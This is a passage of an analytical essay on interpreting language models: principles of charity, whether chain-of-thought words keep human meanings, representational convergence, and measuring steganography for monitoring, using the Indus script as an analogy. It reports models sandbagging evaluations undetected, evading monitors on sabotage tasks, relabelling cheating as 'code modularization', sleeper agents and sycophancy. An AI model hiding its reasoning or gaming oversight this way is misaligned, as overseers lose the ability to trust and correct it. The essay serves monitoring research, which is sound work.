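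Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that people can still learn from a model's output by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, as they might read words in an ant's trail across sand. An auditor could read a chain of thought this way. If the model reliably hides a file after writing "I will hide this file", the sentence is a useful warning whether or not the model meant anything by it.

Even if a model's words are meaningless, that doesn't show that it has no beliefs. Most people think dogs have beliefs, though dogs don't talk. Lewis's interpreter works out an agent's beliefs from all of its behaviour before assigning meaning to its words. The second premise poses a more serious challenge, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for denying that models have communicative intentions are also reasons for denying that they have beliefs about the world beyond their tokens.

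### Safeguards that do not depend on reading a model

Engineers have a practical reason to withhold belief ascriptions. The computer scientist James Mickens argues that the safeguards around a model must not depend on anyone's ability to read its language, because a model's words can be an unreliable guide to its computation. *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (2026) calls this problem linguistic illegibility. It affects both what the model writes and the linguistic features that researchers extract from its activations, so moving from the chain of thought to a verbaliser does not solve it.

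Models can also work with text that people struggle to read. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes BabelTele, a compressed way of writing full of abbreviations, symbols and non-standard expressions. In early informal tests, models could use it to answer questions, recover details and do some reasoning. Unlike steganographic text, such text is visibly strange, but a monitor that relies on ordinary English may still fail on it.

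An alternative is to restrict what a model can do. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) notes that permission controls do not depend on a system's internal state, whereas a capable system could learn to appear aligned, as a clever criminal might pass a psychological evaluation. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, for example, if the testers had cut off Astra's internet access completely, it could not have attacked outside targets, and they would not have needed to know whether it believed those targets were fake.

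*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a similar recommendation from a stronger premise, that language models have no goals, intentions or values at all. It describes alignment as engineering the constraints under which people use the models, and warns that researchers who look for intentions inside a model will neglect the institutions that keep its use accountable. Mickens's argument does not need this premise, because someone who is sure that a model has goals but doubts that anyone can read them reliably has just as much reason to want a firewall.

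The case for withholding belief ascriptions is not a reason to stop trying to read models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents interpretability methods as one layer of defence among several, not as a guarantee of safety. It cites "sleeper agents", models whose deceptive behaviour researchers could detect from activations even though standard behavioural tests missed it. A permission system would catch such behaviour only if it broke a rule. An agent with permission to edit a company's code can add a security flaw without exceeding its permissions, and whoever reviews the change will want to know whether the flaw was a mistake.

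## Whether charity applies to minds formed by training

Asking whether an agent added a security flaw by mistake makes sense only if the agent has something like our concept of a security flaw, is right about most of the code, and usually acts in ways that serve its goals. Davidson's principle of charity permits such assumptions about people, on the ground that interpretation can't start without them. But an assumption can be necessary for interpretation and still be false. A trained network has no childhood, body or ancestry in common with its interpreter, so she needs some other reason to expect it to share her concepts.

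### Davidson and Grandy on disagreement

In a 1974 paper, Davidson argued that the idea of a mind with wholly different concepts from ours makes no sense. People who believe in such minds say that each would have its own conceptual scheme, which organises the world or fits experience in its own way. Davidson answered that a scheme can organise only something with parts, as we organise the clothes in a wardrobe, and if we can pick out the same parts, we share at least those concepts. A scheme that fits all experience is simply a true one. A wholly alien scheme would therefore have to be a largely true language that nobody could translate into ours. But we explain what it takes for a foreign sentence to be true by translating it, as when we say that "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. Without a translation, we would have no reason to call the sounds true, or even a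 language.

Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* applies this to language models. The philosopher Beatrice Fazi had argued that because a model has no senses, it builds a closed world of its own from the relations among words. Denson doubts that the contrast between our world and the model's is coherent, and takes a model's words to be about the same things as ours.

Davidson's argument helps an auditor less than it may seem to. If she can translate nothing, she has no grounds for ascribing beliefs, but what she can't translate may still be harmful. Usually she can translate most of what a system writes and wants to know whether it differs from her on a few important concepts. Davidson thought that in such cases no sharp line separates a different concept from a different belief, and he preferred interpretations on which the speaker agrees with us.

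The American philosopher Richard Grandy proposed another rule, the principle of humanity, in 1973. The interpreter should look for a reading on which the speaker's beliefs and desires relate to one another and to the world much as her own do. She should expect errors that she can explain, and she need not minimize their number. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only person with a real martini is out in the garden, and he happens to be a philosopher. Paul's statement would be true if we took him to mean the man in the garden. Under the principle of humanity, he means the man in front of him and is wrong, as anyone in his place might be.

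The principle of humanity suits networks better than a rule that favours agreement, but it needs adjusting. Early chatbots often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which few literate adults would do, because the models received the word as tokens and not as letters. So the interpreter should expect the errors of something with that input and training, not her own errors. She also has to predict them, because anyone can make up a story about training that fits a mistake after the event. Anthropic's researchers did something like this when they guessed from Claude's unexpected Russian that its training data contained half-translated examples, and then found them.

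### Why words should keep their human meanings

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people wrote. The model can better predict what follows "the server is down, so" if it uses "down" as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the words in a chain of thought should keep roughly their human meanings unless later training changes them. They expect a state to be readable if training shaped it directly to imitate human text or to look good to people, and pushed it only weakly towards anything else. They apply these two criteria to six cases, in roughly decreasing order of readability.

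| State | What training shaped it to do | Should people be able to read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought of a model without reasoning training | Imitate people and look good to them | Yes |
| Drafts of a text diffusion model, which revises a whole passage in rounds | Imitate human text | Yes |
| Chain of thought of a reasoning model | Imitate people, then solve problems | Probably, unless reinforcement learning grows much heavier |
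| Weighted blends of tokens | The same as ordinary tokens | Yes, though the blends could be harder to use |
| Continuous latent states | Often only to solve problems | Perhaps not |
| Ordinary activations | Support later layers | Not without translation |

The way a model learns also matters. Ordinary reinforcement learning works on words the model has sampled, so training mostly explores text it might have written anyway. With continuous states, training can work backwards through each state and adjust its numbers in whatever direction helps the next step. Redwood Research warns that these adjustments need not correspond to any meaning a person could understand.

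Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that reinforcement learning was still by far the weaker influence on chains of thought. Six months later, Astra described a way of cheating as "code modularization". That is one phrase among many ordinary ones, but it suggests that a model's use of words can change on exactly the subjects an overseer cares about while the rest of its text stays normal.

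Researchers test for such shifts by replacing part of the chain of thought with a paraphrase that means the same to people and checking whether the model still solves the problem. If it does worse, the original wording may have carried information that people can't see. Unfamiliar wording alone can also make a model do worse, so the researchers first train it briefly on the paraphrased text.

Even where the argument succeeds, it supports only part of charity. People can understand the content of an intermediate step without understanding the reasoning behind it. If a diffusion model's first draft answers 8 and its second answers 7, we know that its best guess changed but not why. Imitation also does not guarantee true beliefs, since a model that predicts human text well will also predict human myths. It might also pick up concepts that people lack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that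 human reports of experiments depend on physical laws as well as on what the reporters understood, so a model could in principle infer laws that nobody has discovered. They expect such effects to be small in practice.

### Whether networks converge on the same concepts

Activations need a different argument, because nobody trains them to look like English. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. It argues that few representations can serve many tasks at once, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that training favours simple solutions. If the world leads networks to sort things in one way, humans may have come to sort them that way for the same reason.

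Huh and colleagues compare two networks by looking at which items each one treats as similar. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a harbour photograph are a boat, a beach and a bridge in one network, and a boat, a beach and a crane in another. The overlap is two thirds, and the score is the average overlap over all items. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks resembled one another more. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models more closely when captions were compared with the pictures they described. But the highest score between language and vision was 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as a strong match. They also note that researchers often set out to build systems that think like people, which could produce convergence by itself. A system built for one narrow task, they add, might not converge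 at all.

Chance would produce a score of *k*/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours and *n* the number of items. With 10 neighbours among 1,000 items, that is about 0.01, so 0.16 would be well above chance. Other measures of similarity are less reliable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that measures which compare the whole layout of two sets of activations rise as each activation contains more numbers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks of 24 layers have 576 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two of 48 layers have 2,304.

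Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects. They shuffled which items corresponded, recomputed the score many times, and counted only the part of the original score that exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores. The apparent convergence of whole layouts largely disappeared. Language and vision models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts a stronger version of the idea to practical use with embedding models, which turn a passage into a single list of numbers for use in search. Its software learned to translate one model's lists into another's without any matched pairs, using lists from two models that had read different passages. It was trained to produce translations that looked like genuine lists from the target model, returned to the original when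 translated back, and kept similar passages similar. On user queries and answers taken from Wikipedia, the translation of a list was closest to the correct one out of 8,192 between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the models. Three of the five models barely needed translating because their untranslated lists already matched almost perfectly. For the other pairs, untranslated lists almost never matched, so the software had found a real correspondence.

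Translation did not always work on new material. On hospital patient records, translation from one model, Granite, to another, GTR, found the right match 60% of the time, but translation from GTR to a third, E5, found it only 1% of the time. The lists also summarise passages that people wrote, so their agreement shows that networks organise human text in similar ways, but not that they would encode an unspoken suspicion in similar ways.

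Agreement between networks doesn't settle what either of them represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If a state occurs when an animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night, the state might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent horses-or-cows-in-the-dark and always be right. Finding a second animal with the same pattern of responses would not help us decide between these interpretations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what networks are supposed to be converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but rejects the claim that they converge on an underlying reality. An auditor could find that two models group situations in exactly the same way and still not know whether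 their shared state means "this is a test" or "this looks like a test".

### A prior in place of a bilingual

Jha and colleagues could translate between networks because both were trained on English text. Whales have no such link to English, but *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) works out when someone could translate their calls without a bilingual. The method relies instead on a prior, a rule that gives every English text a probability of being something a whale might say. A language model could supply one. GPT-3, for example, rated "The calf nursed from its mother" over 1,000 times more likely than the same sentence about its father. The method then applies a mathematical form of charity, based on plausibility instead of truth, by choosing the candidate translator whose translations are the most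 plausible overall.

One mistranslation can easily sound plausible, but a consistently wrong translator should eventually produce nonsense. If it turns "reef" into "ocean basin", it will sooner or later put sea turtles at the bottom of the ocean. In one of the two models of language that Goldwasser and colleagues analyse, a random fraction *α* of all texts is nonsense that the whales never say and the prior rules out. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the chosen translator's error rate is then at most

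(6/*α*) × max(1/*m*, 16/*T*) × ln(6*N*/*δ*)

where *m* is the number of samples, *T* the number of texts in the source language before the nonsense is removed, and *N* the number of candidate translators.

Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify a translator, so *N* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and a tenth of texts are nonsense. To get the error below 1% with 99% confidence, the formula requires about 4.2 million samples from a language of at least 67 million texts. Both figures roughly double if translators take twice as many bits to specify. A learner given the correct translations would need a comparable number of samples. A richer language also makes the task easier, because wrong translators have more chances to produce nonsense. In a second model, where sentences link pairs of things, as in "sharks eat salmon", some error can remain even with unlimited samples, but it shrinks as the number of links grows.

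The theorem assumes much of what charity assumes, so it doesn't show that charity is justified. It requires that the correct translator be among the candidates and that the prior never give a correct translation zero probability. Goldwasser and colleagues also raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

Both assumptions are harder to defend for activations than for whale calls. In a natural language autoencoder, Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking serve as something like the prior, which biases the method against thoughts Claude would never guess. There are also far more candidates. A verbaliser with 7 billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits to specify, for which the formula would require about 470 trillion samples. That figure is too pessimistic, since neural networks usually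 learn from much less data than their size suggests, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for a translator of that size.

### Agents that could name noise

In 2017 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues had two networks, a sender and a receiver, play a naming game with photographs. Both were given the same two pictures, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender was also told which picture was the target and sent one symbol, and the receiver then had to pick the target. To encourage symbols for kinds of thing, the researchers also tried giving the two networks different photographs of the same two kinds. The networks did well, and early evidence suggested that their symbols stood for concepts in this second version.

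Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both games and then showed the trained networks random noise.

| Version used in training | Success with same photographs | Success with different photographs | Success with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Guessing would succeed half the time. Random noise contains no beavers, so the networks must have been using something else, probably low-level differences between the two images. When the researchers switched which noise image was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of pairs, so the sender seemed to be comparing the images rather than describing one of them.

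In the same-photograph game, the two networks' similarity scores for pairs of images correlated at 0.98 with each other, but only at 0.33 with the scores of the vision network that supplied their input. The sender represented two avocados as unlike, although the vision network had treated them as alike, and it represented a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical. The networks had converged on each other while moving away from our concepts, which is a reason to be cautious about arguments from convergence.

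A charitable interpreter who saw only the photographs would probably have translated the symbols as names of animals and objects. But the game is a better guide to networks that learn to communicate only to succeed at a task than to language models, because nothing in it rewarded human meanings and any difference between two images was enough to win. More behavioural evidence exposed the mistake without anyone having to decode the symbols, which suggests treating a charitable reading as a hypothesis and testing it in conditions far from those that prompted it.

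### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack. In each position, they compared the line of play it chose with weaker lines from its search, and looked for a direction in its activations that separated them. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of the network could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could express those concepts too well.

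Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. These numbers are small, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and there was no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the rise. The grandmasters' comments are also evidence that they had learned something. In one position, a grandmaster had chosen a natural developing move with his bishop. AlphaZero put the bishop where it provoked a pawn advance, which created a weakness near the enemy king that made a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing the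 analysis, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained why.

The teaching did not work for every concept. One concept involved giving up material for space, and a grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero uses many familiar ideas but weighs them differently, giving more weight than people do to space and active pieces, and less to material and king safety.

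The study counts against assuming that a network shares our concepts, but it also suggests that people can learn some of the ones they lack, as Davidson would have expected. Grandmasters and AlphaZero agreed about the rules, the aim of the game and what most positions contained, and that agreement made their differences intelligible. The study also separates two assumptions that charity usually combines, that a system's beliefs are true and that they match the interpreter's. AlphaZero is mostly right about chess, yet an interpreter who assumed that it agreed with her would misread its best moves as blunders. When a system knows more than its interpreter, she should assume that its beliefs are true where she can measure its competence, but not that they match hers.

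### Systems trained to please or conceal

Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true, but she can observe only the ones he utters or accepts. The difference is small for most people on most subjects, but training can make it large. Suppose a model tells one user that a supplement cures colds and tells another, who doubts it, that the supplement is useless. If the interpreter takes both answers as sincere, she has to conclude that the model changed its mind or that "cures" changed its meaning. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded agreement, which she can check by asking the same question without indicating what the user thinks.

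Brown-Cohen and colleagues count text as readable if training shaped it to look good to people. Such training is a reasonable basis for assuming that the words keep their usual meanings, but a risky one for assuming that the text is sincere. Text can reassure people only if its words keep those meanings, and lies depend on them too, so a model can be thoroughly insincere without giving us any reason to doubt what its words mean. For similar reasons, Sheffield and colleagues advise companies to be cautious about training on the chain of thought, even to keep it from becoming garbled, because such training can make it less useful for monitoring.

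If the interpreter cannot assume that the system is sincere, she has to rely more on the assumption that it is rational. As Lewis recommended, she looks for beliefs and desires that make sense of what the system does as well as what it writes. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot establish how an agent's desires lead to its choices, so she has to rely more on the assumption of rationality when the evidence for it is hardest to check.

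### Text, activations and latent reasoning

Of charity's assumptions about a model's text, the most reliable is that the words have their usual meanings. An interpreter can read a chain of thought as ordinary English by default, provided that the model's training still consists mostly of imitating people and that paraphrasing the chain of thought doesn't harm the model's performance. She can expect the model to be about as accurate as the sources it learned from, and more accurate on subjects where tests show that it is. She should not assume that it is sincere on subjects where training rewarded it for giving a particular impression.

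Charity is more useful for suggesting hypotheses about what activations mean than for deciding whether to accept them. A model that predicts human text must track many of the things people write about, and experiments such as swapping a model's representation of France for that of China confirm that models contain and use some human concepts. Different networks also tend to represent the same things as similar. But some activations may have no translation, and an auditor who looks only for concepts she already has would miss unfamiliar ones like AlphaZero's.

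How far charity applies to latent reasoning depends on how the reasoning was trained. Much of the case for interpreting text charitably also applies to blends of ordinary tokens, and in practice only a few of the lines of reasoning in a blend seem to matter. Almost none of that case applies to states that developers trained solely to produce right answers. An interpreter can assume that such states help the model reach its answers, just as she could have assumed that the symbols in the naming game helped the receiver find the target. In either case, she would need separate evidence before taking a particular state or symbol to mean "beaver".

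## Whether hidden reasoning can be inferred before it is decoded

An auditor may have good reason to think that a symbol means something without knowing what it means. Before anyone could read Linear B, Alice Kober showed that words on the tablets changed their endings, and it is hard to see why marks that weren't language would do that. Similar evidence might show that a model's text carries hidden reasoning before anyone can tell what the reasoning is. But scholars have disagreed for over twenty years about whether evidence of this kind shows that the signs of the Indus civilisation are writing.

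### The Indus script dispute

The Indus civilisation flourished from about 2600 to 1900 BCE in what is now eastern Pakistan and northwestern India. Archaeologists have found 4,000 to 5,000 Indus objects that carry signs, including seals, small tablets and pots. There are about 400 different signs. People have published over a hundred decipherments since 1877, and none has won general acceptance.

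Farmer, Sproat and Witzel (2004), in *The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis*, argued that Indus signs never encoded speech and were probably religious or political symbols. Their main evidence is that the inscriptions are short, with an average of 4.6 signs and a maximum of 17 on a single surface. Only 21 or 22 inscriptions survive in Linear Elamite, a script the Indus people's neighbours used, yet most of them are longer than that. In *$10,000 Prize Announced by Farmer, Sproat, and Witzel* (2004), they promised to declare their theory false if anyone found one Indus inscription with at least 50 signs, distributed as in other scripts of the time.

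In 2009, Rao, Yadav and colleagues, in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script*, argued for the opposite view by measuring conditional entropy, which is how uncertain the next sign is once we know the one before it:

conditional entropy = −Σ *P*(*i*) Σ *P*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *P*(*j*|*i*)

Here *P*(*i*) is the share of all signs that are *i*, *P*(*j*|*i*) is how often *j* directly follows *i*, and the sums run over all signs. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

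Suppose a system has three equally common signs, A, B and C. If each is equally likely to come next whatever came before, the conditional entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If B always follows A, C always follows B and A always follows C, the next sign is certain and the conditional entropy is 0. Language should fall in between, because spelling and grammar make some sequences more likely without fully determining what comes next. For example, if the expected sign comes next 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, the conditional entropy is about 0.92 bits.

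Rao and colleagues compared 1,548 lines of Indus signs with English, Sanskrit, Old Tamil and Sumerian. For contrast, they also included human DNA, bacterial proteins, a computer program and two artificial sets, one with no order and one with a rigid order. The Indus lines scored close to the languages, below the DNA and proteins and above the program. They concluded only that this result, given earlier evidence of something like grammar, made it more probable that the signs represent language.

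### Why order alone does not establish language

Many things besides language have a middling conditional entropy. Here are five systems with three signs each.

| System | Entropy of single signs | Conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Any sign can come next, equally often | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| The order is always A, B, C | 1.58 | 0 |
| The order is A, B, C 80% of the time | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| Sun, cloud and rain icons, where 80% of days repeat the day before | 1.58 | 0.92 |
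| Random draws from a bag with eight A's, one B and one C | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The third row might be a very simple language. The fourth is a weather record, and the fifth, the bag, has no order at all. Comparing the two columns shows that the bag isn't a language, because knowing the previous sign doesn't help us guess the next one, but it doesn't rule out the weather record.

In *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (2014), Sproat tried this with real systems, comparing fourteen samples of writing with seven other kinds of symbols, including totem poles, weather forecast icons and the symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones. The two groups overlapped completely. The gods' symbols had the highest conditional entropy of all and Chinese had the lowest, although Rao and colleagues had expected the gods' symbols to follow a rigid order and so to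 have a very low conditional entropy. Sproat also generated 3,373 fake Indus texts by drawing signs at random according to their frequency, and even these came out close to some real languages.

Rao, Yadav and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language* (2010). They said they were not offering a proof and that nobody could prove either view without a decipherment. They compared their result to seeing stripes in a dim jungle, which makes a tiger more likely even though the animal could be a zebra. They listed other features the signs share with writing, such as running in one direction and appearing on many kinds of object, and argued that a non-linguistic system would rarely have all of them.

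This is the right form of argument, but how much the stripes tell us depends on how many other animals have them. In terms of odds,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the signs are language) / (chance of it if they aren't)

If 95% of writing systems and 5% of other symbol systems had a conditional entropy in the observed range, the result would multiply the odds of language by 19. If 80% of other systems fell in that range, it would multiply them by only about 1.2. Sproat's comparison suggests that the second case is closer to the truth. DNA and computer programs are also poor comparisons, since nobody thinks the Indus signs were either. The serious alternative is that the signs were emblems of gods, families or offices.

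Sproat found a better measure, based on how signs repeat. In the text A A B A C D B, three signs repeat an earlier one, and one of them stands directly next to the sign it repeats, so the score is one third. Most of the writing systems scored below 0.1 and the Indus seals scored 0.58, which suggests that the seals aren't writing. But Sumerian, which is certainly writing, scored 0.67, because Sproat had divided it into short texts. The measure partly reflects text length, so it is not fully independent of the earlier argument that the inscriptions are too short.

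Rao, Lee and colleagues replied in *On statistical measures and ancient writing systems* (2015) that Sproat had misunderstood their approach. The dispute continues, and in 2025 Farmer called a million-dollar prize for a decipherment "safely unwinnable".

Both sides agree that the signs meant something to the people who made them, but disagree about whether the signs recorded language. Statistics on the order of the signs have done little to settle the question. Unusual statistics in a model's chain of thought leave a similar uncertainty. The text differs from ordinary English, but whether it carries hidden reasoning depends on how often text differs in that way for other reasons.

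### Steganography as a gap in what readers can do

The usual definition of steganography makes the problem worse because it relies on comparing a suspect text with texts known to contain no hidden message. Under this definition, good steganography is text that nobody can tell apart from those texts. We have no such texts for a model's reasoning, because to collect them we would first have to know which of the model's past texts had no hidden message.

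Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose looking instead at what people or models can do with a text. An auditor chooses a task and gives it to two parties, a receiver who may have the key and an observer of similar ability who doesn't. Each tries the task with the text and without it. A party's gain is its best achievable score with the text minus its best achievable score without it. Then

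steganographic gap = receiver's gain − observer's gain

and dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap, which is 0 if the observer gains as much as the receiver and 1 if the observer gains nothing. A text is steganographic, for that task and that observer, if the gap is positive.

Measuring gains matters because the receiver may be better at the task even without the text. Suppose the receiver scores 60% without the text and 90% with it, while the observer scores 40% and 70%. Each gains 30 points, so there is no gap between their gains.

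In one test, Anwar and colleagues measured how much a model's coded reasoning helped a receiver and observers work out which way up a coin lay after a series of flips. The reasoning raised accuracy by 52 percentage points for a receiver that knew the code and by 37 points for an observer that knew part of it. Dividing the 15-point gap by the receiver's 52-point gain gives a normalised gap of 0.29. For an observer that knew none of the code, the normalised gap was 0.92.

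The auditor can calculate this gap without decoding anything. A reliable gap would justify saying that a text carries something the receiver can use and the observer can't, even if nobody ever works out what it is. Statistics on the order of the Indus signs could not justify that claim about them, and there is no longer a receiver to test.

The account assumes that the auditor can copy the text, show it to both parties, and score their responses without letting either party do real damage. It also assumes that the hidden content makes a difference during the test. If a model leaves itself a note that matters only next month, a test that ends today will miss it.

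The auditor also has to choose the right task. Anwar and colleagues tested texts in which the words were disguised but the numbers were still readable. The gap was near zero when the task was to answer the maths question that the text worked through, but large when the task was to tell whether the text mentioned being evaluated. An auditor who was worried about mentions of evaluation but tested only the maths would have cleared a text that hid them.

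The choice of observer matters just as much. A weaker observer can gain more from a text than the receiver does because it has more to learn, which makes the gap negative. In another test, giving the observer more time to think reduced the gap because the observer sometimes worked out the code. A suitable observer may be hard to find for the most advanced models, since an older model is likely to be less able and a copy of the same model would have the key to the code.

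A positive gap also doesn't show that a model intends to hide anything. A mathematician's rough notes help her more than they help an equally able colleague who doesn't know what her abbreviations stand for. By this definition the notes are steganographic, though she isn't hiding anything. Anwar and colleagues define steganography by its effects, which is sensible for detection, but an auditor needs further evidence about why a model writes as it does to say that it is concealing something.

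A gap also does not show that the hidden content is reasoning, because the text might contain only an answer that the model had already worked out in its activations. To show reasoning, the auditor would need evidence that the model used earlier parts of the text to work out later ones.

### Illegible text and encoded text

A text is illegible if people can't make sense of it, and encoded if it carries content that a reader needs a key to use. A page of random letters is illegible but contains no message, and good steganography hides a message in text that reads normally. As Anwar and colleagues point out, checking whether a chain of thought looks strange can therefore flag text that has no hidden message and miss text that has one.

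In 2025 the evaluation group METR published a report on GPT-5 that included some of its reasoning. Readers noticed that words such as "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow" appeared where their dictionary meanings made little sense. The model also sometimes wrote quotation marks, apparently in place of different words at different times. The same vocabulary had appeared in the reasoning of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but one reader had not seen it in reasoning from DeepSeek and Qwen models. This suggests that something in OpenAI's training produced the vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether the words served a purpose in the reasoning.

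*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) offers a possible explanation that doesn't involve secrecy. The paper compares nine recent models with human writers in chats, coding sessions and essays. All nine used rare sequences of words more often than people do, and more often paired lifeless things with verbs that suit living ones, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." Most also strung nouns together and left out optional words more often in conversation.

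The researchers then used software to translate the models' sentences into Japanese and back. This roughly preserved the content but made most of the difficult features less common, so a plainer wording was usually possible. Translation software tends to produce common phrases whatever the original text, which could explain some of the change. But text from older Llama models changed much less, so this tendency probably doesn't explain all of it.

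Clark and colleagues suspect that training for maths and code rewards models for packing more information into fewer words. To test this, they trained a small model to turn data about events into English sentences and penalised it for length. When they let the model drift freely from its original style, it almost always chose the shorter of two equivalent wordings, for instance by leaving out an optional "that". It did the same with "that" in phrases it had not been trained on, but the effect spread to only one of four unrelated constructions.

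This shows that pressure for brevity can make a model's English less human without anyone intending it, but it does not show that this happened to the larger models. The study looked at features that slowed readers in past experiments and did not test readers itself. Difficult English is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features.

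### Four explanations of an odd word

Brevity explains the use of "calendar it" better than the use of "marinade". "Marinade" saves several words if it stands for something like "leave this plan for now and come back to it", but none if it stands for "wait". An odd word in a chain of thought could be part of a private code, shorthand for something longer, a habit left over from training, or noise.

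The most useful test would be to replace the seemingly meaningless word with another that is equally meaningless there and see whether the model's behavior changes. Deleting the word would be a worse test, because that would also remove the extra forward pass that any token provides, which the model might be using.

| Explanation | Model's accuracy after the replacement | What else we should see |
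|---|---|---|
| Private code | Falls | An equally able observer gains less from the original text than the model does, even with the full context |
| Shorthand | Falls | The observer can work out the meaning from context, and a plain phrase works as well |
| Habit | Stays the same | The word turns up at predictable points, such as changes of plan |
| Noise | Stays the same | The word turns up anywhere |

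In practice the results would be harder to interpret, because unfamiliar wording can itself confuse a model. The researchers should therefore also replace some ordinary filler words and compare the effects. The line between shorthand and private code is also unclear, as the mathematician's notes show, so it would help to know what the word stands for when it does matter. A word that stands for "check the units" is probably shorthand, while one that appears mainly when a model is about to break a rule deserves more suspicion.

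A related test is to paraphrase a whole chain of thought. In a version that Anwar and colleagues attribute to Anthropic, researchers train one copy of a simpler model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases, then check whether the copy trained on the originals does better. A difference might mean only that the paraphrase left out a step of the openly stated reasoning. If there is no difference, any hidden content may have survived the paraphrase, or the simpler model may not have learned to use it.

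Outsiders can't easily do any of this for GPT-5, because OpenAI does not normally give them the model's raw reasoning. The published excerpts show that the use of "marinade" is strange, but they aren't enough to determine which of the four explanations is right.

### Current evidence

The current evidence about hidden reasoning is mostly reassuring. OpenAI reported no sign in GPT-6 Astra of steganographic reasoning, which is reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, September 2026) found that models have much more trouble learning to reason this way than learning to hide a message in such text or to reason in openly illegible text. A model that can do either of the easier things may therefore still be unable to reason in disguise. According to the paper, nobody has yet observed such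 reasoning in a deployed model, although models could learn an easy version of it under some conditions.

OpenAI's negative result is reassuring only to the extent that its tests were likely to find hidden reasoning if it was there. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% estimate that a model reasons this way, and her tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, her estimate should fall to about 2% if they catch such reasoning 80% of the time, but only to about 8% if they catch it 20% of the time. Schulz and colleagues' finding supports a low starting estimate, but nobody knows how often existing tests would catch steganographic reasoning in a released model.

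A model can also hide what it is doing without steganography. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice on sabotage tasks. It was less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. If a model leaves something out, the text may contain no hidden content, and an observer would gain as much from the text as the model does.

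## How to test a reading when nobody holds the key

When a receiver gains more from a text than an equally able observer does, an auditor knows that the text carries something, but not what. If someone offers her a reading, such as "the model suspects it is being tested" from a verbaliser, she can't look up the right answer. But she can try the same method on cases where she knows the answer, check whether it also finds meaning where there is none, and look for signs in the translation that it came from the source.

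### Reasoning in ROT-13

One way to test a reading is to train a model to reason in a code the researchers already know. Fang and Marks (2025) did this with a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They collected its responses to ordinary prompts, left the final answers in English and converted the reasoning to ROT-13, a Caesar cipher that moves each letter 13 places, so that "state" becomes "fgngr". After training on about 85,500 of these responses, the model reasoned in ROT-13 by itself. Anyone could break this cipher by trying 25 shifts, but Fang and Marks tested whether the reasoning could be recovered from the model's activations alone. They could then check the result against the decoded ROT-13 text.

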